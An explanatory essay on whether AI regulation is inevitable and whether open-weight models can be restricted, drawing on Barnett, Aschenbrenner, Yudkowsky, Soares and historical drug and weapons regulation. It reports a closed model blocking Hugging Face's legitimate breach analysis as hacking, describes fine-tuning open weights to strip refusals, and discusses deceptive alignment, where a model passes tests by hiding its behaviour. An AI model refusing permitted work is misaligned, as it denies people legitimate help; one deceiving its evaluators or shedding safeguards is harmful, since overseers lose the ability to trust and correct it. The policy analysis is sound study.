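# Is AI regulation inevitable, and can open models be banned?

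## What do the two claims say?

Arguments about AI policy often rest on one of two predictions. The inevitability claim is that governments will regulate AI once it is dangerous enough, whatever any one developer does. The futility claim is that restrictions will fail, because anyone can copy, host and run a model that its developer has published. Each claim has modest and bold versions, and evidence for a modest version only weakly supports a bold one.

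### Models and their weights

The systems at issue are general-purpose models, programs that can write text and computer code, generate images and do many other tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, describes how developers build them. A model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, given by a number called a weight. During training, the developer feeds the network a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Whatever the model has learned is stored in the weights. Once training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

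Pre-training, the first stage, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on selected material to change how it behaves, for example to make it better at reading medical images or refuse harmful requests. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, is a cheaper way to produce a capable model. According to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. Few organisations can afford to pre-train a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, but copying the finished model only requires downloading it.

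Only the developer or a licensed host holds a closed model's weights. Customers send requests through a chat application or a programming interface, and some developers also let them fine-tune the model remotely. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1. People often call these models "open source", although most developers withhold the training data and training code, and some attach restrictive licences. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) doubt that such licences restrain anyone who wants to ignore them. They note that Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

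Open weights have several advantages. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines and keep its data there, researchers can examine the weights, and developers can adapt the model to a language that large companies neglect. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* gives an example from 2026. After a break-in, Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models, asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack, but the model's safeguards treated the request as attempted hacking and blocked it. The company then did the analysis on its own servers with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

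### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer can switch off a closed model within hours. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, to cut foreign nationals off from two new models. The letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). In Willison's (2026) log of his own requests, one of the models answered until 9:58pm and then returned an error.

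Published weights have no such switch. After the first downloads, copies sit on machines that the developer cannot list, and every holder can pass the file on. Websites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete their copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Someone more determined can look for a copy that another person has uploaded elsewhere or stored at home. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes releases as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Z.AI, which makes GLM 5.2, co-wrote that framework, so a publisher of open models acknowledges this too, not only its closed competitors.

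Besides being unable to recall the model, the developer can no longer see what people do with it or cut off a user who abuses it. If the developer discovers a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it. Safeguards inside the model are also easier to remove, because a user with the weights can fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. Once one person uploads the modified model, others can use it without repeating the work. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken the safeguards by accident.

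Anyone can download an open model, but running the largest ones well takes expensive hardware or rented computing power in a data centre. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Even at one byte per parameter, the file would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a personal computer's memory can hold. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, but smaller models do not have this protection.

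How much an irreversible release matters depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. A model no more capable than those already in circulation adds little risk. But Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk.

### Regulation, pledges and bans

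Regulation here means binding public rules, ranging from reporting duties to licensing. A company's promise to test its models does not count, even if the company publishes it in a detailed safety framework. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and found that most risk management was still voluntary. The difference matters when companies disagree, because one may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another freely publishes an equivalent, as Özcan and colleagues observe.

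A measure can involve the government without being binding. The executive order on AI that the US president signed in June 2026 contained no mechanism for stopping a release, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) noted. The White House framework that followed relies on voluntary cooperation and leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The European Union has both voluntary and binding measures. Developers may choose whether to follow the code of practice for general-purpose models, which helps them comply with the AI Act, but the Act itself is law.

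A ban is narrower than regulation, and the word is of little use until one knows what it forbids. There are five possibilities:

- release, so that a developer may not publish the weights;
- hosting, so that websites and cloud companies may not store the model for others or run it for them;
- use, so that a business, a public agency or a private person may not run the model or build products on it;
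- possession, so that keeping a copy is an offence even if the holder never runs it;
- training, so that a developer may not make the model in the first place.

Bans differ greatly in how many people a government must watch. A ban on training frontier models applies to a handful of organisations with very large data centres, while a ban on possessing models applies to everyone with a hard drive. Many proposals are also conditional. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the White House once considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Such a rule regulates hosts that can meet the conditions and bans hosting by those that cannot. A ban may also single out models by country of origin. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI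 Competition*, nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such in the summer of 2026. The discussion was about Chinese models, most of which are open-weight.

### The inevitability claim

Barnett (2023) set out the inevitability claim at length in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, written soon after President Biden's executive order on AI safety. He thought strong regulation was likely "regardless of what the AI risk community does". He argued against the premise that society will ignore the dangers of AI until it is too late, which he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity.

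In its weak form, the claim that AI regulation is inevitable means only that some regulation will come. This had already happened by 2026, when the EU had its AI Act and Bengio and colleagues reported that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn voluntary safety practices into legal requirements. The weak claim implies very little, because even a requirement to file a form would make it true.

The middle form is that regulation will be strict enough to make a developer test, change or hold back a model that it would otherwise have released. Barnett made this claim. He expected rules to become stricter and wider as capabilities grew, and he gave a 60 to 90 per cent probability that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. His examples included testing a model in a simulation and having a separate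 "lie detector" model evaluate its answers. Such rules may not last, however. Biden's order, which Barnett had taken as a clear sign of a serious response, was rescinded by President Trump in January 2025.

The strong form adds a deadline by predicting that strict rules will arrive before serious harm does. Barnett's reasons tend to support this. He expected capabilities to increase noticeably over years, which would give people time to study failures in weaker models, and he stressed that governments had reacted in 2023 while AI was still relatively harmless. But a forecast for 2035 doesn't settle which comes first, since someone can accept the 2035 figure and still expect a disaster in 2030. The deadline also makes the claim easier to test, because the strong form is false if serious harm occurs before strict rules are in place. Without the deadline, the prediction is only that governments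 will act once AI is "dangerous enough", so its defenders can explain every year without strict rules by saying that AI is not dangerous enough yet.

The clause "whatever any one developer does" needs its own evidence. It means that governments would have reached the same outcome even if one company had kept quiet, lobbied harder or held back a model. Barnett's text does not establish this, because he was writing about a community of researchers and advocates. A leading developer can change events in other ways, by releasing a model that alarms officials or causing an accident that moves them to act.

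Some of Anthropic's critics reject the clause outright. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an outside AI adviser to the White House, accuses Amodei, the company's chief executive, of "regulatory capture", meaning that he uses fear of AI to obtain strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet. Others blame the company's warnings for the June order against its own models. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) cites a Financial Times count in which 5 of every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei that year concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The count is not evidence that Anthropic's statements influenced anyone in government.

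The clause may also hold for whether governments regulate but not for when they do it or whom the rules affect. Barnett urged his readers to work on making regulation thoughtful and well-targeted. That advice makes sense only if outsiders can influence the content of regulation, and developers presumably can too.

### The futility claim

The weak form of the futility claim is that nobody can erase a published model. Almost no one disputes it. In a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, which sells closed models, Amodei agreed with Z.AI that released weights cannot be withdrawn.

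The middle form of the claim is that a ban will not much reduce the model's use. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* made a version of this claim in its headline, that downloadable weights could make an American ban "nearly impossible to enforce". Whether the claim is true depends on who is using the model. A listed company with auditors and government contracts is much easier to find than a person with a private copy. One of Axios's sources expected procurement rules, public pressure and the threat of trade restrictions to push American companies away from Chinese models without an outright ban. Amodei relied on the same distinction when he objected to a ban on business use. He argued that it would do nothing about attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses, not that businesses would disobey it. A ban can therefore sharply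 reduce total use without reducing the most dangerous use.

The strong form, that no restriction on open models can work at any stage, does not follow from the weak form. A government can try to limit the supply of chips before training, and it can require tests or forbid publication before release, while the developer still holds the weights. Irreversibility is a common argument for acting early. Tse and colleagues want developers to set more cautious thresholds before an open release because so few controls remain afterwards, and Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety. Amodei accepts that weights cannot be withdrawn and opposes a general ban on open models, but he supports mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release and controls on selling chips to China. He concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means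 that China would have to take part. Anyone who defends the strong form has to show that measures of this kind fail too.

### How the claims combine

The inevitability claim is about whether governments will act, and the futility claim is about whether their action will work on open models. Neither implies the other. Barnett believed that governments would act but thought it plausible that badly designed rules would do little to reduce the risk of extinction. The futility claim could be true even under strict regulation, because rules can bind the developers of closed models without controlling open models.

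If both claims are true, governments regulate the companies they can reach, and open models keep circulating outside the rules. If only the inevitability claim is true, governments act and their restrictions also limit the spread or use of open models. If only the futility claim is true, governments fail to act in time, and restrictions on open models would have failed anyway. If both are false, workable restrictions exist but governments may never adopt them, and a single developer's actions could decide the outcome.

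In practice, beliefs about one claim can affect the other, since officials who expect a ban to fail have less reason to attempt it. Because this only affects political motives, all four outcomes remain possible.

The question became practical in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to switch off two closed frontier models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. In July, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which scored near the top of industry benchmarks. At the time, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models that many American companies already used.

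## Why would governments regulate powerful AI whatever any one developer does?

The case that regulation is inevitable starts from how people usually respond to danger. Barnett gave three premises: people think ahead and often take advice from informed experts, AI capabilities will rise continuously and noticeably over years, and safety is a natural thing to care about. None of these is about a particular company. To conclude that governments would regulate whatever any one developer does, we must also assume, as Barnett did not state, that if one company holds back, a rival will soon do what that company would have done.

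### Barnett's premises

Barnett's main evidence that people think ahead came from 2023, when prominent scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction, Britain held a summit on AI safety and Congress held a hearing, all while AI was still fairly harmless. He inferred from the timing that impressive language models had prompted these events, rather than a special push by effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which many people work on AI risk. If he is right, governments pay attention to AI as it becomes more capable, with or without campaigners. But the timing doesn't quite establish this. A surprising chatbot may alarm people, but someone still has to write an open letter, and the people readiest to do so had been worrying about AI for years.

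Taking expert advice does not always lead to rules either. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demands for better evidence helped to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985. They consider evidence irreplaceable but warn that too high a standard of proof makes governments neglect certain risks. They want the first rules to help governments find and study the evidence. Experts disagree about AI risk, so an official who waits for them to agree may consult them for years without regulating anything.

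The argument depends mostly on the premise that progress will be gradual, because foresight and concern are of little use without time to act. Barnett thought that if deception by AI systems proved very hard to detect, evidence of that would accumulate over the years and regulators would adjust. Some of the evidence would come from "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study them.

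People care about safety, but they also care about jobs, cheap services and military strength. Barnett's premise doesn't establish which concern prevails when they conflict.

Oliver Habryka, another participant in these debates, had told Barnett that he did not expect governments to adopt any testing regime robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model passes its tests by concealing what it would do outside them. Barnett responded with his forecast of a 60 to 90 per cent chance of American rules on deception before 2035. Besides simulations and lie detectors, he thought the rules might require developers to alter a model's weights and then question it, search its internal workings for hidden motives, or run many slightly different copies in the hope that one would expose the others. He did not claim that any of these methods was foolproof, so his forecast could come true even if a deceptive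 model passed every test the law required.

### New harms and national security

Barnett supported his view with Stefan Schubert's comment on a scenario in Marius Hobbhahn's *The next decades might be wild*. In the scenario, a malicious person uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about a thousand people, and the public forgets the story as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert thought this implausible and expected a much stronger reaction. He reasoned that people understand oil spills and one spill does not normally make them fear many more, whereas AI is a new and poorly understood technology that becomes more powerful every year.

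Schubert had made the general point in 2016, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. Forecasters too often assume that people will sleepwalk into a disaster, he argued, partly because it is easier to extend a trend than to work out what people will do to stop it. His examples included the Y2K computer bug and predictions that the world would run short of resources. He also listed conditions under which people do sleepwalk:

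- the disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react;
- it is unclear whether it will occur at all;
- voters do not find it vivid enough to override more immediate concerns;
- conflict or free-riding prevents cooperation;
- the problem is technically harder than people thought.

Schubert named artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do knowledge work at or above the human level, as a possible example of an unclear disaster. AGI could plausibly meet the other conditions too. A general tendency to be too pessimistic is therefore weak evidence about AI in particular.

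Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued from national security instead. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he called it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence, or AI much smarter than humans. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that once officials recognised AI as a decisive military technology, they would want protection against foreign spies that no company could provide alone, and would not leave such power under the sole command of a chief executive. He thought companies could join a national effort more or less voluntarily, without being nationalised, in a relationship like the Defense Department's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

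In both of Aschenbrenner's main precedents, the government acted late. In February 2020 almost nobody in America took Covid seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. In 1939 Einstein wrote to the president about an atomic bomb, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not start until December 1941. Aschenbrenner accepts that the government will again be late and clumsy, and he is unsure when it will act, but he does not doubt that it will.

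Aschenbrenner's argument supports state control rather than regulation. He thought regulation might suit slower progress but feared it could not cope with a crisis that changed every week. A government racing to build superintelligence before China might impose strict secrecy and skip the safety tests that Barnett predicted. Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, also objected that the claim of imminent AGI rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. The June 2026 order against Anthropic resembles the intervention Aschenbrenner described in that officials acted abruptly and by letter, but it covered only who may use two models, which is much less than a national project.

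### When is one developer replaceable?

Replaceability, the premise that connects these arguments to a single company's behaviour, has two parts. First, if several developers are approaching the same capability, one developer's restraint delays its arrival only until another gets there. Second, governments react to the capability itself, whichever company demonstrates it. If both parts are true, restraint changes when regulation happens but not the outcome.

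If one company would reach a worrying capability in January and its closest rival in July, the leader could delay that capability by six months by stopping. With a dozen companies close behind, the delay may be only a few weeks. If the closest rival is four years behind, governments would have four years in which they could prepare. The premise that one developer's decision makes little difference is therefore strong when there are many near-equal rivals and weak when there is one clear leader. Aschenbrenner expected the rising cost of computing to leave two or three leading players, which would put the frontier between those two cases. He also thought that competition could push all of them to race, and that a country might want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, which is possible only if it has a lead.

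Even a short delay can matter if it comes at the right time. In a debate beneath Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, guessed that a one-year pause around when AGI arrives would have about half the benefit of a ten-year pause. Barnett replied that roughly 0.7 per cent of people die in an ordinary year. If advanced AI could have saved them, a year's pause has to reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than that to be worth it for people alive today. He thought a pause could plausibly do so, but doubted the explanations he had heard of how it would help. They were discussing a pause for everyone, and one company's restraint would usually buy less time. Still, someone who shares Kokotajlo's view can't dismiss that restraint just because all it does is cause a delay.

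Governments may also fail to notice a new capability, because a developer can use a model internally while delaying its release. Barnett's premise that progress will be visible would then fail when it matters most. Kokotajlo therefore proposed, at minimum, requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project.

Publishing the weights is different again, because one release is enough to make a dangerous model widely available. Suppose that each of five developers independently has a 20 per cent chance of publishing such a model. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If one developer firmly refuses, the chance falls only to 59 per cent. With two developers, the same refusal cuts it from 36 to 20 per cent. But a single developer that decides to publish raises the chance to 100 per cent, however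 many there are. Real developers watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, and a refusal may make rivals more cautious or leave them a bigger market. Either way, the possibility that others will publish means a developer need not believe that its restraint will prevent the harm, but does not show that its own release would be harmless.

Who develops a model can also affect how governments respond. An alarming closed model from an American company would likely lead to rules for that company and its customers, while an alarming open model from China would more likely lead to restrictions on imports or hosting. One firm's restraint may therefore change which rules governments adopt, even if they were going to adopt some anyway.

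### How a problem becomes a law

Barnett assumed that officials would notice rising capabilities and act on them. Political scientists have studied both steps. John Kingdon, who interviewed people involved in American health and transport policy, described three streams in policymaking in a 1984 book. According to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the problem stream contains issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream contains proposed solutions, and the politics stream consists of party strength, interest groups and the national mood. Change becomes possible when advocates join the three during a short window of opportunity. A frightening problem may lead to speeches but no new policy if nobody has a proposal, and a good proposal may not be adopted for years if the politics are unfavourable.

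Policy windows can open because a statistic worsens or because of a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm. Thomas Birkland narrowed the idea of a focusing event so that he could measure it. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible future harm, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

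Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change the dominant issues on the agenda in their area. But Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, stresses that no event guarantees a change of policy. An event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it does not create new politics by itself. DeLeo and colleagues add that single events tend not to open policy windows, which usually open only after experience accumulates. In the United States, for example, school shootings repeatedly draw attention but seldom lead to new law, because the rival sides fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

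Delay helps those who want to block a change. In 1972, Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, learns what solving it would cost, and then loses interest. According to Birkland, advocates therefore hurry to attach their proposal to the event, while opponents slow the process until the discussion turns from alarm to expense. The cycle can still produce major legislation. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which substantially changed spill prevention and response and outlasted the public's alarm.

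That case complicates Schubert's contrast between oil spills and AI. According to a summary of Birkland's *After Disaster*, public outrage over the visible damage from the Exxon Valdez ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. Birkland also found that the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, whose effects were intangible, had less concrete results in an already polarised debate. The more familiar hazard produced the clearer law. Two cases cannot refute Schubert, who was predicting fear more than statutes, but they suggest that visible damage and a less divided political arena can matter more than novelty. Both might be missing when AI causes harm.

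Barnett relied on gradual progress to give society time, but gradual change rarely brings the sudden shock that opens a window for new policy. DeLeo and colleagues examined this problem in the case of COVID-19, which experts had expected and which unfolded slowly compared with an earthquake. By early 2021 the pandemic had profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the news media, but it did not fit the classic definition of a focusing event and had not led to robust learning about similar hazards. DeLeo and colleagues also note that when warning signs accumulate very quickly, as in the swine flu outbreak of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, they can get onto the agenda much as a sudden disaster does. Rapid AI progress might have the same effect, which would help Barnett's case.

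The passage of a law is not evidence that a government has understood the problem. DeLeo and colleagues observe that many laws passed after disasters merely send more money to existing programmes. Agenda-setting theory therefore gives fair support to the prediction that some regulation will come, but much less to the prediction that it will be strict enough to stop a release.

### "No fire alarm"

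In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people would never collectively recognise that it was time to act. He started from a 1968 experiment in which Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three students did not react. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation is that each person looks to the others to see whether the smoke is serious, while everyone is trying to look calm.

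He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, yet people leave the building when it rings. The alarm lets everyone know that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by getting up. He thought AI would produce plenty of warning signs but no such alarm, because people could always dispute what a given advance meant. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, much of what people learned was that chess was easier than they had supposed.

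Yudkowsky argues that experts are also poor at forecasting technology. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one. AI researchers did no better in a survey reported in a 2017 paper. Those asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 50 per cent chance within 44 years. Others were asked a slightly different question, about all occupations, and gave a 50 per cent chance within 121 years. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suspected that the order of the questions explained much of the gap, but the answers still depended heavily on the wording.

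Barnett replied that this pessimism depended on a particular assumption about how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had described "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team makes a few discoveries and sets off an intelligence explosion with little warning. Society would have no reason to regulate such a project beforehand. Barnett thought that AI had instead become a visible industry, and that the reaction of 2023 showed people responding before any disaster. He was right that the industry is visible, because a model that needs tens of thousands of chips and serves millions of customers is hard to overlook.

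But the reply does not fully answer Yudkowsky's objection. He claimed that experts would keep arguing about whether smoke meant fire, and he never denied that smoke would appear. Governments can make modest rules while experts disagree, because people don't have to agree that AGI is near to require developers to report break-ins or test whether their models help with weapons. A rule that stops the industry's most valuable product probably does need at least something close to that agreement. So his objection mostly weakens the strong form of the inevitability claim, in which strict rules come before serious harm.

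A reader of the essay suggested a partial remedy. People obey fire alarms largely because schools have drilled them since childhood, so societies could choose a signal in advance and practise responding to it. For AI, that would mean agreeing beforehand which test result triggers which restriction. *Preparing for a warning shot* says almost nobody is doing this work, even though the assumption that AI would give no warning looks weaker than it used to.

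### Would a warning shot help?

A warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger without causing the full catastrophe. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), Nate Soares doubted that one would achieve much, arguing that the pandemic had already tested the idea. He had urged his allies to treat policy on biological risk as practice for AI policy, and he judged that they had accomplished approximately nothing. Even after COVID-19, governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Few economic interests support that research, whereas enormous ones favour rushing ahead with AI. He reasoned that if governments fail to act in the easier case, nobody should count on them to act on AI.

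Soares considered two answers. The first was that AI might go well with only small and imprecise government interventions, a view he said he did not really understand. The second was that governments may respond when sensible advisers are senior enough, and that those advisers will have risen further by the next crisis. He had some sympathy with the second answer but was sceptical that good advisers have much influence. He concluded that anyone who relies on a warning shot has to explain why sensible people would have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

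Readers answered Soares with cases of strong government action, including the response to the September 11 attacks, the repairs before Y2K and the American programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. One described a much better experience of influencing pandemic policy in Britain. Another noted that campaigners outside this circle expect major legislation to take six to ten years, and said it was therefore too early in 2022 to judge the effort. A defender of Soares replied that AGI is harder than any of those problems, so the question was whether advisers could make a government perform better than any government ever had. He saw no sign of that in the pandemic.

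Soares and the readers who criticized him were partly answering different questions. He wanted a response good enough to prevent catastrophe, while they showed that governments sometimes respond strongly, which is all Barnett's middle claim requires. One failure is also weak evidence about a large government whose competence can vary widely between fields.

Even competent governments can also have trouble recognizing a warning. A reader of *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quoted the essayist Gwern's observation that a "warning shot" is a conclusion, not a fact. By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so what one person considers a warning, another may consider a minor bug that an engineer can easily fix. The essay itself emphasizes preparation, and argues that several earlier warnings failed because even the experts did not agree at the time about what was happening. Birkland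 similarly found that large events become symbols, and that each side gives them the meaning that suits its own policy.

### Competition between states

A government that understands the danger may still decline to regulate because it fears that a rival country will not regulate. *Regulation and AI Risk*, an overview on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, traces this argument to John McGinnis. He wrote in 2010 that regulation would have to be global to succeed, that nations might race one another, and that governments should therefore fund safe research instead of restricting the rest. Kaushal and Nolan added in 2015 that rules would give a speed advantage to any project willing to evade them. More recently, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes governments pursuing deregulation in the name of innovation and geopolitical competitiveness, while companies warn that compliance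 costs will drive development to countries with looser rules.

Part of McGinnis's case is weaker now that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. He thought that people could do AGI research in a garage, which would make it far harder to detect than a nuclear programme. Matthew Scherer replied in 2015 that large companies and public bodies were becoming more prominent in the field and that regulators could reach them. Scherer's argument is the stronger one for leading models, but not for the smaller models that follow them.

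The overview reports arguments on both sides about whether states would cooperate. Shulman and Armstrong suggested in 2009 that AGI would be so destabilising that world leaders might cooperate more than usual. Gubrud had argued in 1997 that molecular nanotechnology, the manufacture of goods atom by atom, could make countries more self-reliant and cooperation considerably harder, and that AGI could contribute to this. Goertzel and Pitt wrote in 2012 that regulation might need a "Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes the possibility of AGI evident to the public and policymakers. They worried that full AGI might follow soon afterwards. Governments need much longer to negotiate a new arms control treaty, so even leaders who want to cooperate may run out of time.

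Competition also affects which rules a government prefers. Rules that slow down domestic companies seem to help the rival, but rules that protect secrets, restrict exports or keep out foreign products can help a country compete. Aschenbrenner wanted extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers so that America could win. A country in a race may therefore regulate a good deal and still not require safety testing. This is a serious problem for the claim that regulation is inevitable, because its defenders usually mean rules that reduce the danger, and rivalry encourages rules with other aims.

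### The fear of bad rules

Barnett worried less about a lack of regulation than about hasty and ignorant regulation. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 with strong support from both parties. The law made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on copyrighted works, even for people who infringed no copyright. Some critics say it did little to reduce copying and discouraged research around the world on cryptography, which legislators did not understand.

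Maxwell Tabarrok went further and questioned whether governments are suited to the task at all. In the discussion of his essay, he argued that firms can be better than governments at weighing future costs, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A retiring farmer has a reason not to exhaust the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician nearing the end of a term has no similar incentive. Another participant objected that this argument proves too much, because democracy would be pointless if representatives followed only self-interest. Tabarrok granted that firms' incentives are badly misaligned in important ways. A company that causes a catastrophe also bears only a small part of the loss, so its share price cannot reflect the full harm.

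Kokotajlo objected to the essay that advocates of regulation already knew how often it misfires, and that leaving AGI unregulated was even more dangerous. Richard Ngo, another participant, replied that there was a significant chance that the sweeping controls favoured by people who consider doom very likely would themselves cause a catastrophe, either by leading to totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. Kokotajlo answered that he wanted targeted measures, not more AI regulation in general. He also feared that the largest companies would shape the rules to suit themselves, so that any pause would exempt the firms that most needed to stop. He did not expect a general pause, because he thought the corporations were too powerful to allow one.

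His fear weakens the claim that governments would regulate whatever any one developer does more directly than anything in Yudkowsky or Soares. If companies can capture the rules, what a leading company asks for, opposes or quietly accepts partly determines what the law requires. Barnett's advice to work on the quality of regulation depends on this kind of influence, but it also assumes that regulation is certain enough to come that securing it needs less attention. Schubert saw the danger in that assumption when he wrote about sleepwalking. He warned that optimistic predictions can defeat themselves by persuading people that they need not act, just as predictions of disaster can by spurring people to act.

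## How reliably, and how late, were earlier dangerous technologies regulated?

The prediction that governments will regulate AI once it is dangerous enough is appealing largely because they have regulated other dangerous technologies. Drug companies must test their products, for example, and nobody may build a private atomic bomb. But a list of regulated technologies can't show how often regulation fails to come, so the seven American cases below include some in which the government acted within a year and others in which it took decades or still had no general rule at the end of 2025. Each delay is measured from the first clear evidence of harm to the day the president signed, or an agency issued, the first lasting national rule.

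| Case | First clear evidence of harm | First binding national rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested drugs (sulfanilamide) | 11 October 1937 | 25 June 1938 | 8½ months |
| Thalidomide | 15 November 1961 | 10 October 1962 | 11 months |
| Atomic weapons | 6 August 1945 | 1 August 1946 | 12 months |
| Cigarettes | 1950 | July 1965, a warning label | 15 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1924 | 6 December 1973 | 49 years |
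| Social media | Disputed; leaked research in 2021 | Only narrow rules by the end of 2025 | Still open |
| Gain-of-function research | No confirmed disaster | Only limits on federal funding, from 2014 | Cannot be calculated |

Several of the starting dates are open to dispute, and moving them changes the gap a good deal.

### Three laws within a year

In June 1937, a salesman for S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee drug company, reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which doctors used against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, because no law required toxicity tests. The American Medical Association received the first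 reports of deaths on 11 October. The US Food and Drug Administration's chronology, *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, gives a toll of 107 deaths, while *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995) gives 105.

The FDA could seize the bottles only by charging the company with misbranding, because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol and it did not. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal power to recover the drug. Nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists joined the search. With help from local officials, they went through thousands of order slips, questioned the firm's 200 salesmen, and recovered 234 of the 240 gallons. These methods would not work for a file that anyone can copy.

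President Roosevelt signed the new drug law on 25 June 1938, and from then on companies had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The gap of eight and a half months understates how long Congress took, because the first version of the bill dated from 1933 and, according to FDA historians, languished for five years. According to Ballentine, the head of the FDA pointed out in 1937 that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had already killed and blinded people.

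Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness, harmed many more people. On 15 November 1961, the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the manufacturer that he suspected the drug of causing severe malformations. More than 10,000 babies worldwide had birth defects attributed to it, according to Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. President Kennedy signed stricter drug rules in October 1962.

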